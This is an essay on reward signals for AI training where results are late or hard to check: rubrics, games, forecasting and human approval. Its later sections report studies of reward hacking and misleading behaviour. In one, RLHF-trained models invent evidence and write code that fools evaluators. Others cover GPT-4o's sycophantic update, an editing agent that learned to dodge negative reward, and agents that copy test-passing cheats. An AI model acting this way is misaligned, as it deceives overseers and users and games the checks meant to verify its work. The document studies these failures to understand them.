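Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, learn general criteria from expert writing instead of matching its words. They began with a problem in existing judges. When leading language models compared sections of academic papers with versions written by other models, they chose the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. With an ordinary rubric, the model's version scored higher every time. One reason was that the rubrics rewarded coverage. The models got credit for summarizing the whole paper in each section, while the human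 authors lost marks for details they had sensibly left out.

To correct this, Li, Jin and colleagues remove a passage from an expert's published text and have a model write a replacement. They revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the rubrics score the expert's passage above the model's, then train the policy on those rubrics. They can repeat the process to find remaining weaknesses.

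For fiction, the researchers used public-domain books from Project Gutenberg and gave the original author's continuation a score of 10. Training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 2.8 to 8.2. The best of the other models they tested, Anthropic's Claude 5 Opus, scored 6.8. In a small blind comparison, the researchers themselves preferred the trained model's continuation to that of the model before training by 19 to 1. They noticed that before training, the model often used clichéd or weak similes, such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth".

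One model uses these rubrics to check whether a text has features that distinguish the chosen authors' writing from another model's. Some of those features may concern quality, but others may only show that a human wrote the text, and a policy could learn to score well on those without writing better. The fiction score also came from the same kind of rubric that the researchers used in training, although a different model applied it. Public-domain books are mostly old, so the method may also favour older prose.

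### Hiding a fact that a checker can verify

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns writing into a guessing game. Five players, which start as copies of the same model, each write a story from the same prompt, but one of them, the "spy", sees the prompt with 20% of its text hidden. The players then read all five stories and vote for the one they think the spy wrote. A program can check every vote exactly because the spy's identity is known.

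This exact check applies only to the voters. A writer's reward depends on how many votes it receives:

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_{\text{spy}} - \bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}\,(m_{\text{spy}} - \bar m) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar m)$$

Here $m_{\text{spy}}$ is the number of votes for the spy, $m_j$ is the number for another writer $j$, and $\bar m$ is the average for the four writers who saw the full prompt. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how strongly the votes count. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and one innocent writer gets two. The spy's reward is −2.5, the wrongly suspected writer gets −0.875, and the other three get +1.125 each. The program can check the votes against the spy's identity, but the innocent writer still loses reward because of the two wrong votes. So the writers are still learning from opinions, which now come from players who are rewarded for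 spotting missing information.

Those opinions track quality to some extent. Over 100 games, stories that received more votes tended to rank lower when OpenAI's GPT-4o judged them. Ten doctoral students also ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They ranked the trained model's stories above the original model's in 80% of cases on one set of prompts and 85% on the other.

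The method also did about as well as rubric training that used GPT-4o as the judge. It won 48% to 49% of comparisons and avoided about $900 in judging costs. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, which may have favoured the model trained on its scores.

A writer could exploit the game by repeating details from the prompt to prove it had seen them. An original story that leaves out some of those details might look like the spy's work. The game could therefore discourage the kind of selection that Li, Jin and colleagues found in expert writing.

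### Whether readers now prefer the results

In human tests, several training methods have improved AI fiction for at least some readers. Motwani and colleagues' three annotators preferred the trained model's stories in 70.5% of comparisons, and the doctoral students preferred Wang and colleagues' model by a wider margin. The two studies used different methods and readers, so a quirk of one judging model can't explain both results.

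But these comparisons were all against the same small model before training, which is a weak baseline. Motwani and colleagues' trained model, with 4 billion parameters, beat an untrained model with 14 billion in only 27.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2. The result also depends on the judge. On another writing benchmark, the trained model beat its original version in 69.3% of comparisons when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but in 59.2% when Claude 4.5 Opus was.

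It is less clear how the best models compare with good human authors. Li, Jin and colleagues scored every model they tested below the human authors, but they used rubrics they had selected for favouring human writing. Their tests of ordinary judges on academic prose gave the opposite result. A blind test in which many readers compared new stories by strong models with new stories by published authors would be better evidence than either.

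When readers in a blind test choose one model's stories 70.5% of the time, that is direct evidence that those readers prefer them. But it doesn't establish that other readers would agree, or that anyone would still admire the stories in ten years.

It also doesn't show how well the stories work as a collection. Each annotator judged 500 pairs but rated every pair separately. A model that always wrote the same clever twist could win most of those comparisons, even though anyone who read ten of its stories in a row would soon be able to predict the ending.

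## Strategic work: late outcomes and the role of luck

A business plan eventually succeeds or fails, whatever anyone thinks of it. If a bakery chain opens its first foreign shop in Lisbon and aims to make a profit within three years, the accounts will show whether it did. In this respect, strategic work such as choosing a market or a research idea looks more like programming than fiction.

A chain that opens a shop in Lisbon instead of Copenhagen might judge the decision by the shop's accounts three years later. Those accounts partly reflect luck, such as whether a rival opened across the street, and contain nothing about the plan the chain turned down. A programmer choosing between two functions can run both, but a profit of €200,000 in Lisbon doesn't show whether a shop in Copenhagen would have earned €400,000 or gone bankrupt.

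### How many launches it takes to measure judgement

Luck averages out over enough results, but it can take a very large number of them. Imagine one strategist whose market entries succeed 55% of the time and another whose entries succeed 50% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of entries needed from each to tell them apart:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.50 \times 0.50)}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

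The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of concluding that two equally good strategists differ, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the real difference.

A developer who compares two coding models can easily collect results from 3,120 test runs. If each run takes ten seconds, they all take less than nine hours on one computer. A bakery chain that entered two countries a year would need 1,560 years to collect as many results.

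Bigger differences are easier to detect. Telling a strategist with an 80% success rate from one with a 50% rate would take about 36 market entries each by the same formula, but few people make that many in a career. With ten entries each, the 50% strategist will have more successes than the 55% strategist about a third of the time, so a board that promotes whoever has the better record will often promote the weaker one.

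A model could learn from results this noisy if it had enough of them, but nobody can rerun a business thousands of times in parallel, as Dwarkesh Patel argues.

### Feedback that misleads in one direction

More data doesn't help if the feedback is wrong in the same way every time. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives plentiful, accurate feedback on each judgement, and "wicked" if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth's example was a doctor in a New York hospital in the early 20th century who predicted which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor's hands were spreading the disease.

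*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the situation in which people learn something with the one in which they apply it. An environment is kind if the information in the two matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. A kind environment can still be very noisy. A larger sample helps with noise but may not help with a systematic mismatch.

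Strategic decisions have both problems. Hogarth and colleagues describe several kinds of mismatch, and all of them could affect the bakery chain's directors:

| Mismatch | What goes wrong | In the bakery chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing results** | People see results only for the options they chose | The directors never learn how the rejected cities would have done |
| **Survivorship bias** | Failures drop out of view | They study chains that still trade abroad and overlook those that closed |
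| **Special treatment** | The choice itself improves the result | Head office sends its best manager to the city it picked |
| **Hot-stove effect** | People avoid whatever went badly once | After a loss in Lisbon the chain stays at home, and can't find out whether it was just unlucky |

Suppose the directors approve ten plans over the years and seven succeed. Their judgement would look good even if seven of the ten plans they rejected would also have succeeded. In that case their choices added nothing, and approving a hundred more plans wouldn't reveal it.

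People don't reliably notice when their feedback is bad. Hogarth and Soyer argue in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management* (2016) that people are typically unaware of the conditions in which they learned from experience, so they can act on false beliefs. In the four experiments in *Unable to Tell Kind from Wicked Environments* (2018), people were insensitive to whether feedback on outcomes was useful.

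### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitive judgements were wrong. Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions worked, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they compared their views, expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed.

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably predict what will happen, which the paper calls high validity. People must also have a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders can develop this intuition because burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse, and the commanders have seen many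 fires. Experienced nurses can likewise spot infections in newborns before a blood test does.

Kahneman and Klein think there are almost no useful cues for predicting share prices or long-range politics. They cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Luck alone doesn't prevent skill from developing. A poker player can lose a well-played hand, but good play wins more often, and a regular player gets thousands of hands to learn from. Cues such as local rents or how much bread people buy may also help predict whether shops abroad will succeed, but a director who expands abroad three times in a career has little chance of learning which cues matter.

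The same director may be excellent at setting prices and choosing sites near home, where results arrive within months. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and believe it is normal among professionals. Uneven skill encourages overconfidence because people get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy because an intuition based on skill feels the same as one that isn't.

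An experienced strategist who approves an AI system's plan may therefore never have had the feedback needed to judge such plans well. The approval is good evidence that the plan is persuasive but much weaker evidence that it will work. If developers train a reward model on many such approvals, it will learn what persuasive plans look like. They could instead collect ratings after the consequences are known, but for the Lisbon shop that means waiting three years.

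Statistical formulas can do better than people when the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were more accurate than human judges in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. Much of the advantage comes from consistency, because a person may judge the same case differently on different days. In a study of 29 clinicians, even a statistical model of each clinician's own judgements was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

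A reward model might likewise judge plans better than the strategists whose choices it learned from, because it could average out their inconsistency. It would still keep any mistake they consistently made. A formula fitted to real outcomes could correct such mistakes, but it needs a measurable result, many similar cases and conditions that don't change much. Lenders have all of these for personal loans, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers, but a chain that has never opened a shop abroad has no similar cases of its own.

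### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Experts' advance judgments of plans are usually hard to check because organisations rarely carry out the plans they reject. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) avoided this problem in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* by randomly assigning ideas to researchers, who then carried them out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24. All concerned ways of prompting language models, and expert reviewers had already scored them in an earlier study.

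Each of the 43 participants had three months to turn one idea into experiments and a short paper. They could adjust details such as the dataset but not the main method, and spent 103 hours on average. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or a model had thought of the idea. These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
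|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| **Excitement** | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| **Effectiveness** | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| **Overall** | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas before people tried them, but that lead disappeared afterward. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that reversal could be due to chance.

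The main reason seems to be that the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and some said they were assuming it would. After the experiments, nearly all the reviews discussed the results. Reviewers also noticed problems they had seldom considered before, such as high computing costs and missing comparisons with simpler methods.

Differences in how people carried out the ideas explain less. In six projects based on AI ideas, participants replaced a proposed study of human judges with an automatic evaluation, which was cheaper but less convincing. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions. Participants also spent less time on AI ideas (94 hours, compared with 113 for human ideas), which may have lowered the scores a little, though reviewers rated the code equally good for both.

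Individual ideas' scores before and after they were carried out were only weakly correlated. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. Some of this weakness must come from noise in the reviews, because the final scores were still expert opinions, although the experts could now see results. The study also covers only one narrow kind of research and a model from 2024. Even so, using the first scores as a training reward would have favoured the AI ideas for an advantage that didn't last.

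Getting better scores took participants about 4,400 hours of work for 43 results, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero run scored 512 attempts in every training step. Si and colleagues suggest that AI agents could eventually carry out the ideas themselves. That could considerably shorten the wait for research that consists of writing and running code, but not for a bakery whose results depend on three years of sales.

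### AI advice to small businesses in Kenya

A randomised trial can supply some of the missing information about what would have happened otherwise. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a random half got a WhatsApp contact connected to OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other half's results show roughly how the first half would have done without the AI adviser.

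The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The researchers found no sign that the two groups had asked different questions or received different advice. The difference in results seems to come from which suggestions the owners chose to follow.

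Choosing to follow a suggestion is a form of approval, and the struggling owners seem to have approved advice that hurt them. Their profits would also be an inconsistent reward for training the adviser. If the adviser gives two owners the same ten suggestions and each follows a different three, one owner's profits may rise while the other's fall. The adviser would then get a high reward from one owner and a low reward from the other for identical work.

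The trial tested an old model, and effects in subgroups are less certain than an overall average. It measured the effect of having an adviser but didn't randomize individual suggestions, so it can't show which suggestions were good or what any particular owner would have earned without them.

### Cutting a plan into questions that resolve

A whole plan succeeds or fails once, but it depends on many smaller predictions. Will rents in central Lisbon rise by more than 5% this year? Will the largest local rival open another shop before June? Will the new shop sell 500 loaves a day in its second month? Each has a definite answer within months, so a forecaster who answers hundreds of such questions builds a record that others can check.

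The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2$$

$p$ is the forecast probability, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest estimate. For example, if an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30.

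Developers can use the negative of this score as a reward. They can avoid most of the wait by using past events, as long as the model sees only information from before the forecast date. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, along with the news headlines available at the time. Their largest runs added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw the questions in date order and only once each, because repeating them would have let it memorise the answers.

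The usual training formula made the model badly overconfident because its last step divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. For example, an event might have a 90% chance of happening, and the model might make four attempts, two forecasting 90% and two forecasting 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecasts score better by 0.01. If it doesn't, they score worse by 0.19, so they are worse on average, as they should be. But in both cases, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better forecasts an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1. The 100% forecasts therefore get +1 nine times out of ten and −1 the other time, which pushes the model towards certainty.

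With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%. The corrected model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for that too.

On 1,265 later questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.215 (lower is better). The average of seven forecasts from the best trained model scored 0.190, slightly better than OpenAI's much larger o1 at 0.202. The betting market did much better than all three, at 0.151.

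Later work reports larger gains. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27%, and it beat a model from the same family that had seven times as many parameters but lacked this training. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models to forecast events that haven't happened yet. It stores each forecast with its reasoning and updates the model once the outcome is known. Three open models improved over successive days of training. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents to forecast the same event on several dates as new information comes in, which is closer to what a strategist does while carrying out a plan.

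AI forecasters now compete with very good human ones. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points in a comparison on 96 questions. By spring 2026, their lead was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that they led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie. The best individual forecasters are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the latest round.

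The bots' progress shows that a task with late, noisy outcomes can be within reach of AI when there are enough separate questions. It doesn't prove that training on outcomes caused the improvement, because the results compare finished systems, and better general models would also help.

### What forecasting leaves out

Questions in forecasting contests are mostly short-term. A typical example from spring 2026, according to Metaculus, is how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Training has a similar limit, because a question from 2010 about the world in 2020 is no use for a model that has already read about 2020. Unless developers train a model only on old text, they have to use events that were decided after its training data ended, which usually leaves a window of months or a few years. If Kahneman and Klein are right about long-range politics, more practice on short-term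 questions may not help much with long-term ones.

The choice of questions is also disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, when the superforecasters had worked largely alone, and that the questions weren't the ones decision-makers ask. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but another of its points matters for strategy. One older model's forecasts had almost perfectly matched the market prices it was shown, and a system that relies on market prices will do much worse where no market exists, as with a bakery's first shop in Lisbon.

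A strategist also needs to know what will happen if the chain chooses Lisbon and what will happen if it chooses Copenhagen. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters at least as good as the best people on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts like these as a remaining challenge. They are hard to check because if the chain opens in Lisbon, nobody can score the forecast for Copenhagen. A system could therefore be consistently wrong about the options its operators reject and still keep an excellent record.

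Forecasts can't determine what a company should aim for either. One director may want the foreign shop to make money within three years, while another would accept ten years of losses to build a famous name. They could agree on every probability and still disagree about the plan. Someone also has to think of an option before anyone can forecast its outcome. If the chain would do better selling frozen dough to foreign supermarkets, it won't learn that from accurate forecasts about shops in Lisbon and Copenhagen.

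## When operators approve work that is wrong

If the bakery chain's directors approve an AI system's plan for a shop in Lisbon, their one click covers both the aim of opening abroad, which is theirs to choose, and the rent forecast, which may be wrong even if they approve it. A developer who trains on that click can't separate approval of the aim from approval of the forecast.

### Four meanings of approval

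Approvals also differ in what the operator meant by them. The function that reads dates from British invoices could receive four kinds:

| Meaning | Example | What a developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Permission** | The agent asks whether it may replace the old function, and the operator clicks "yes" | The operator allowed the change |
| **Acceptance** | The operator merges the new function and closes the task | The operator is willing to use it |
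| **Satisfaction** | The operator gives a thumbs up because the agent was quick and pleasant | The operator liked the experience |
| **Checked verdict** | The operator runs the function on 200 old invoices with known dates and finds no mistakes | The function works on those 200 invoices |

Software can easily record permission, acceptance and silence as the same event. An operator may give permission because the change is easy to undo, or accept a result with known flaws because the deadline is today. Silence is even weaker evidence that the work is correct, since an operator who doesn't complain may never have opened the file.

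The operator's approval should be final on matters of goals and taste. If the operator wants day-first dates, that is the requirement, even if a colleague would have chosen another format. If a reader enjoys a ghost story with a twist, that approval is also final, because the story was partly meant to be enjoyed. Operators can regret such choices, for example when they remember the American supplier, but then they are changing their own specification.

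The operator's approval is only evidence about whether the function reads 03/04/2025 as 3 April, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the operator looked at.

### The argument for training on approval

The case for using approval as a reward has four premises:

1. For many tasks nobody can write a good checker, but the operator knows what they need.
2. Operators approve correct work more often than wrong work.
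3. Training on approval makes the approved kinds of work more common.
4. Operators still approve correct work more often than wrong work after training has changed what the model produces.

If all four premises hold, further training should keep making correct work more common. The second is usually true of a competent operator, and the third describes what reinforcement learning does. The fourth is weak because training removes only the errors that operators catch.

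Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, of which 40 are correct, 50 have obvious errors and 10 have hidden errors. The operator approves 90% of the correct attempts, 10% of those with obvious errors and 90% of those with hidden errors. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that after each round of training the model produces the same mix of attempts as the operator approved in the round before. Youden's J is here the approval rate for correct work minus the approval rate for wrong work.

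| | Correct | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Approved | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0.67 |
| **After one round** | 72% | 10% | 18% | 82% | 0.29 |
| **After two rounds** | 79% | 1% | 20% | 89% | 0.05 |

Training on approval nearly doubles the share of correct work at first. But the share then settles at 80%, because the operator approves work with hidden errors exactly as often as correct work. By this point the operator approves almost everything, so approval gives almost no information about whether a particular attempt is correct.

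A small bias towards attempts with hidden errors would do more damage. If the operator approved 95% of them, perhaps because they sounded more confident, they would outnumber the correct attempts after 26 rounds.

### Testing the weak premise on people

Wen and colleagues tested the fourth premise directly. They asked people to judge a model's work from before and after reinforcement learning, then compared those judgments with the correct answers. The judges weren't told which version of the model had produced the work.

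The programming task used the two-test reward and a coding model with 7 billion parameters. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

The other task was reading comprehension. A 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 received a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues ran the training with two different reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models.

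Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts in both tasks. The table shows how their judgements changed after training.

| | Programs | Reading, reward from similar verdicts | Reading, reward from general preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval rate** | Up 14.3 points | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points |
| **Evaluators' error rate** | 31.3% → 45.7% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| **Share of wrong work approved** | 29.6% → 47.9% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

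Correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues show that with the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. The 58.5% error rate is worse than guessing, since there were only two answers to choose from. The last row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase there can't come from a change in which problems the model failed.

The student evaluators put in no less effort on the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Even so, 90% of the students made more mistakes than before.

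Their explanations suggest why. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the student's tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on testing. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find, and the evaluator rejected it.

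In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. In one case it included economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became correct more often, and they misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

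The study has limits. The models were small, and the evaluators had little time and gave only a verdict and a confidence level. The coding model also trained only on the two-test reward, not on human approval. However, that reward correlated with the students' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63).

### A rerun with the missing facts restored

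Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll raised a more serious criticism after inspecting the code and rerunning part of the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, they explain that the training code cut the reading passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage.

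A policy in that position can't learn to answer correctly, so the main thing left to learn is how to sound convincing. In the rerun, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but removed the added text, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the text mattered a lot. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means missing text alone doesn't explain the original result.

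Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, since people with only a few minutes can't check a long passage either. That fairly describes many operators, but the researchers didn't mention the cuts in the original paper, and they presented the training as standard practice.

The rerun didn't repeat the human study and covered only the general reward model. It examined programming only briefly. The code for that task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs. The length limit may have encouraged dense code, which could partly explain why the students found the programs hard to read. Still, the two-test reward was weak by design, so this criticism applies less to the programming result than to the reading result.

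The rerun also supplies a number that Wen and colleagues' main results leave out. It found that 35% of the coding model's programs were correct before reinforcement learning, which allows a rough estimate of J. If $m$ is the share of correct programs that the students rejected, then

$$31.3\% = 0.65 \times 29.6\% + 0.35 \times m$$

This gives $m \approx 34\%$. The students approved about 66% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.36. If 35% of programs were still correct after training, the same calculation gives a J of about 0.10, while an estimate based on the rise in total approval gives about 0.24. The students' verdicts therefore lost roughly 33% to 70% of their power to separate correct programs from wrong ones.

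The two studies suggest that much depends on what information the source of the reward has. A reward model without the passage mostly rewarded persuasion, while one that had the passage and was trained on ordinary human preferences helped the policy learn to answer correctly.

### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o's flattery

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that training on users' feedback can mislead, and that it has done so in real products. A well-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

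The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, so nobody can say how much of the problem the ratings caused.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

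The trial with users was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it measured whether people were pleased. A model that has learned to please people will do well in such a trial, and adding more users would only have made the result more precise. The expert testers were useful because they were judging something other than user approval.

Users may have sincerely liked each answer they gave a thumbs up. Someone who wants to quit their job tonight may like an answer that calls the plan brave, and find out only months later whether it was good advice. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

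Paid evaluators have a similar bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Training AI to score well on models of those preferences sometimes made its answers more agreeable and less truthful.

### Accepted suggestions as a reward

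Code editors collect approvals on a much larger scale. Cursor trains its edit-prediction model on the suggestions programmers accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. Fresh feedback partly addresses the problem with the fourth premise, because programmers are always judging suggestions from a model close to the current one, but it can't help with errors they don't notice.

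Cursor reports that this training led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and reject far fewer. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but anyone who saw only the acceptance rate might think the model had become much better at writing code, when it may mainly have learned when not to make a suggestion.

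GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a related problem with the coding assistant Copilot. A heavy focus on how often programmers accept suggestions could favour large numbers of short, simple ones. GitHub now also counts how much accepted text stays in the programmer's code. This is better evidence, because people often delete a suggestion once they have had time to read it. It still wouldn't catch the month-first date function, which would stay in the code until somebody noticed a wrong date.

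Cursor has also trained Composer, an agent that makes larger changes, on users' responses. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor released a new version every five hours, and the agent's edits lasted slightly longer and complaints fell slightly. But the model also learned to issue broken commands to the editor and to ask unnecessary questions, because it avoided negative rewards when it made no edit for users to reject.

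A single approval could soon cover much more work. Dwarkesh Patel imagines an AI system at the end of 2027 that works with someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the underlying model would absorb everything the system had learned that week. If the system had freed space on a full disk by deleting the login records, and nobody had noticed before approving the week's work, the model could learn that habit along with the good ones.

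### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

People can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR in which 16 programmers did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects. They had worked on those projects for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

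The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

These were experts on their own projects, and they had just done the work. But they each did a task only once, either with AI or without it, so they had no direct way to compare the two. The bakery's directors have the same problem with the cities they turn down.

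The trial measured time, so it doesn't show that the programmers approved faulty code. Other programmers reviewed most of the work, and Becker and colleagues note that the code these projects accept rarely contains mistakes. The trial does show that satisfaction with a tool can be a poor measure of its effect.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) published early results from a second trial with 57 programmers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (plausibly between 38% less and 9% more). The newcomers took 4% less time (between 15% less and 9% more).

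METR considers these figures unreliable, and they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

People's own estimates of AI's effect on their work have meanwhile grown. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times faster and, depending on the wording of the question, made their work 1.4 to 2 times more valuable. The difference makes sense if people use AI for quick jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an attractive dashboard for data that few people will look at.

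METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and thought both had overstated the gain.

### When other agents see an approval

An approval can change what AI systems do even when nobody is training them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to submit correct code that failed the test or report the test as faulty.

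Only 7% of agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

No person had approved any of these cheats. "Accepted" meant only that the code had passed the tests, but many agents seem to have treated it as permission to break the rule. They often cited the acceptance as a reason for cheating, and stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed only the label. When Vaid added one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, single agents had no cheat to copy. Of those that read a sentence saying that code which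 passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence.

Permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents also copied cheats that the record labelled as rejected. They could still see in the record a method that worked. When Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

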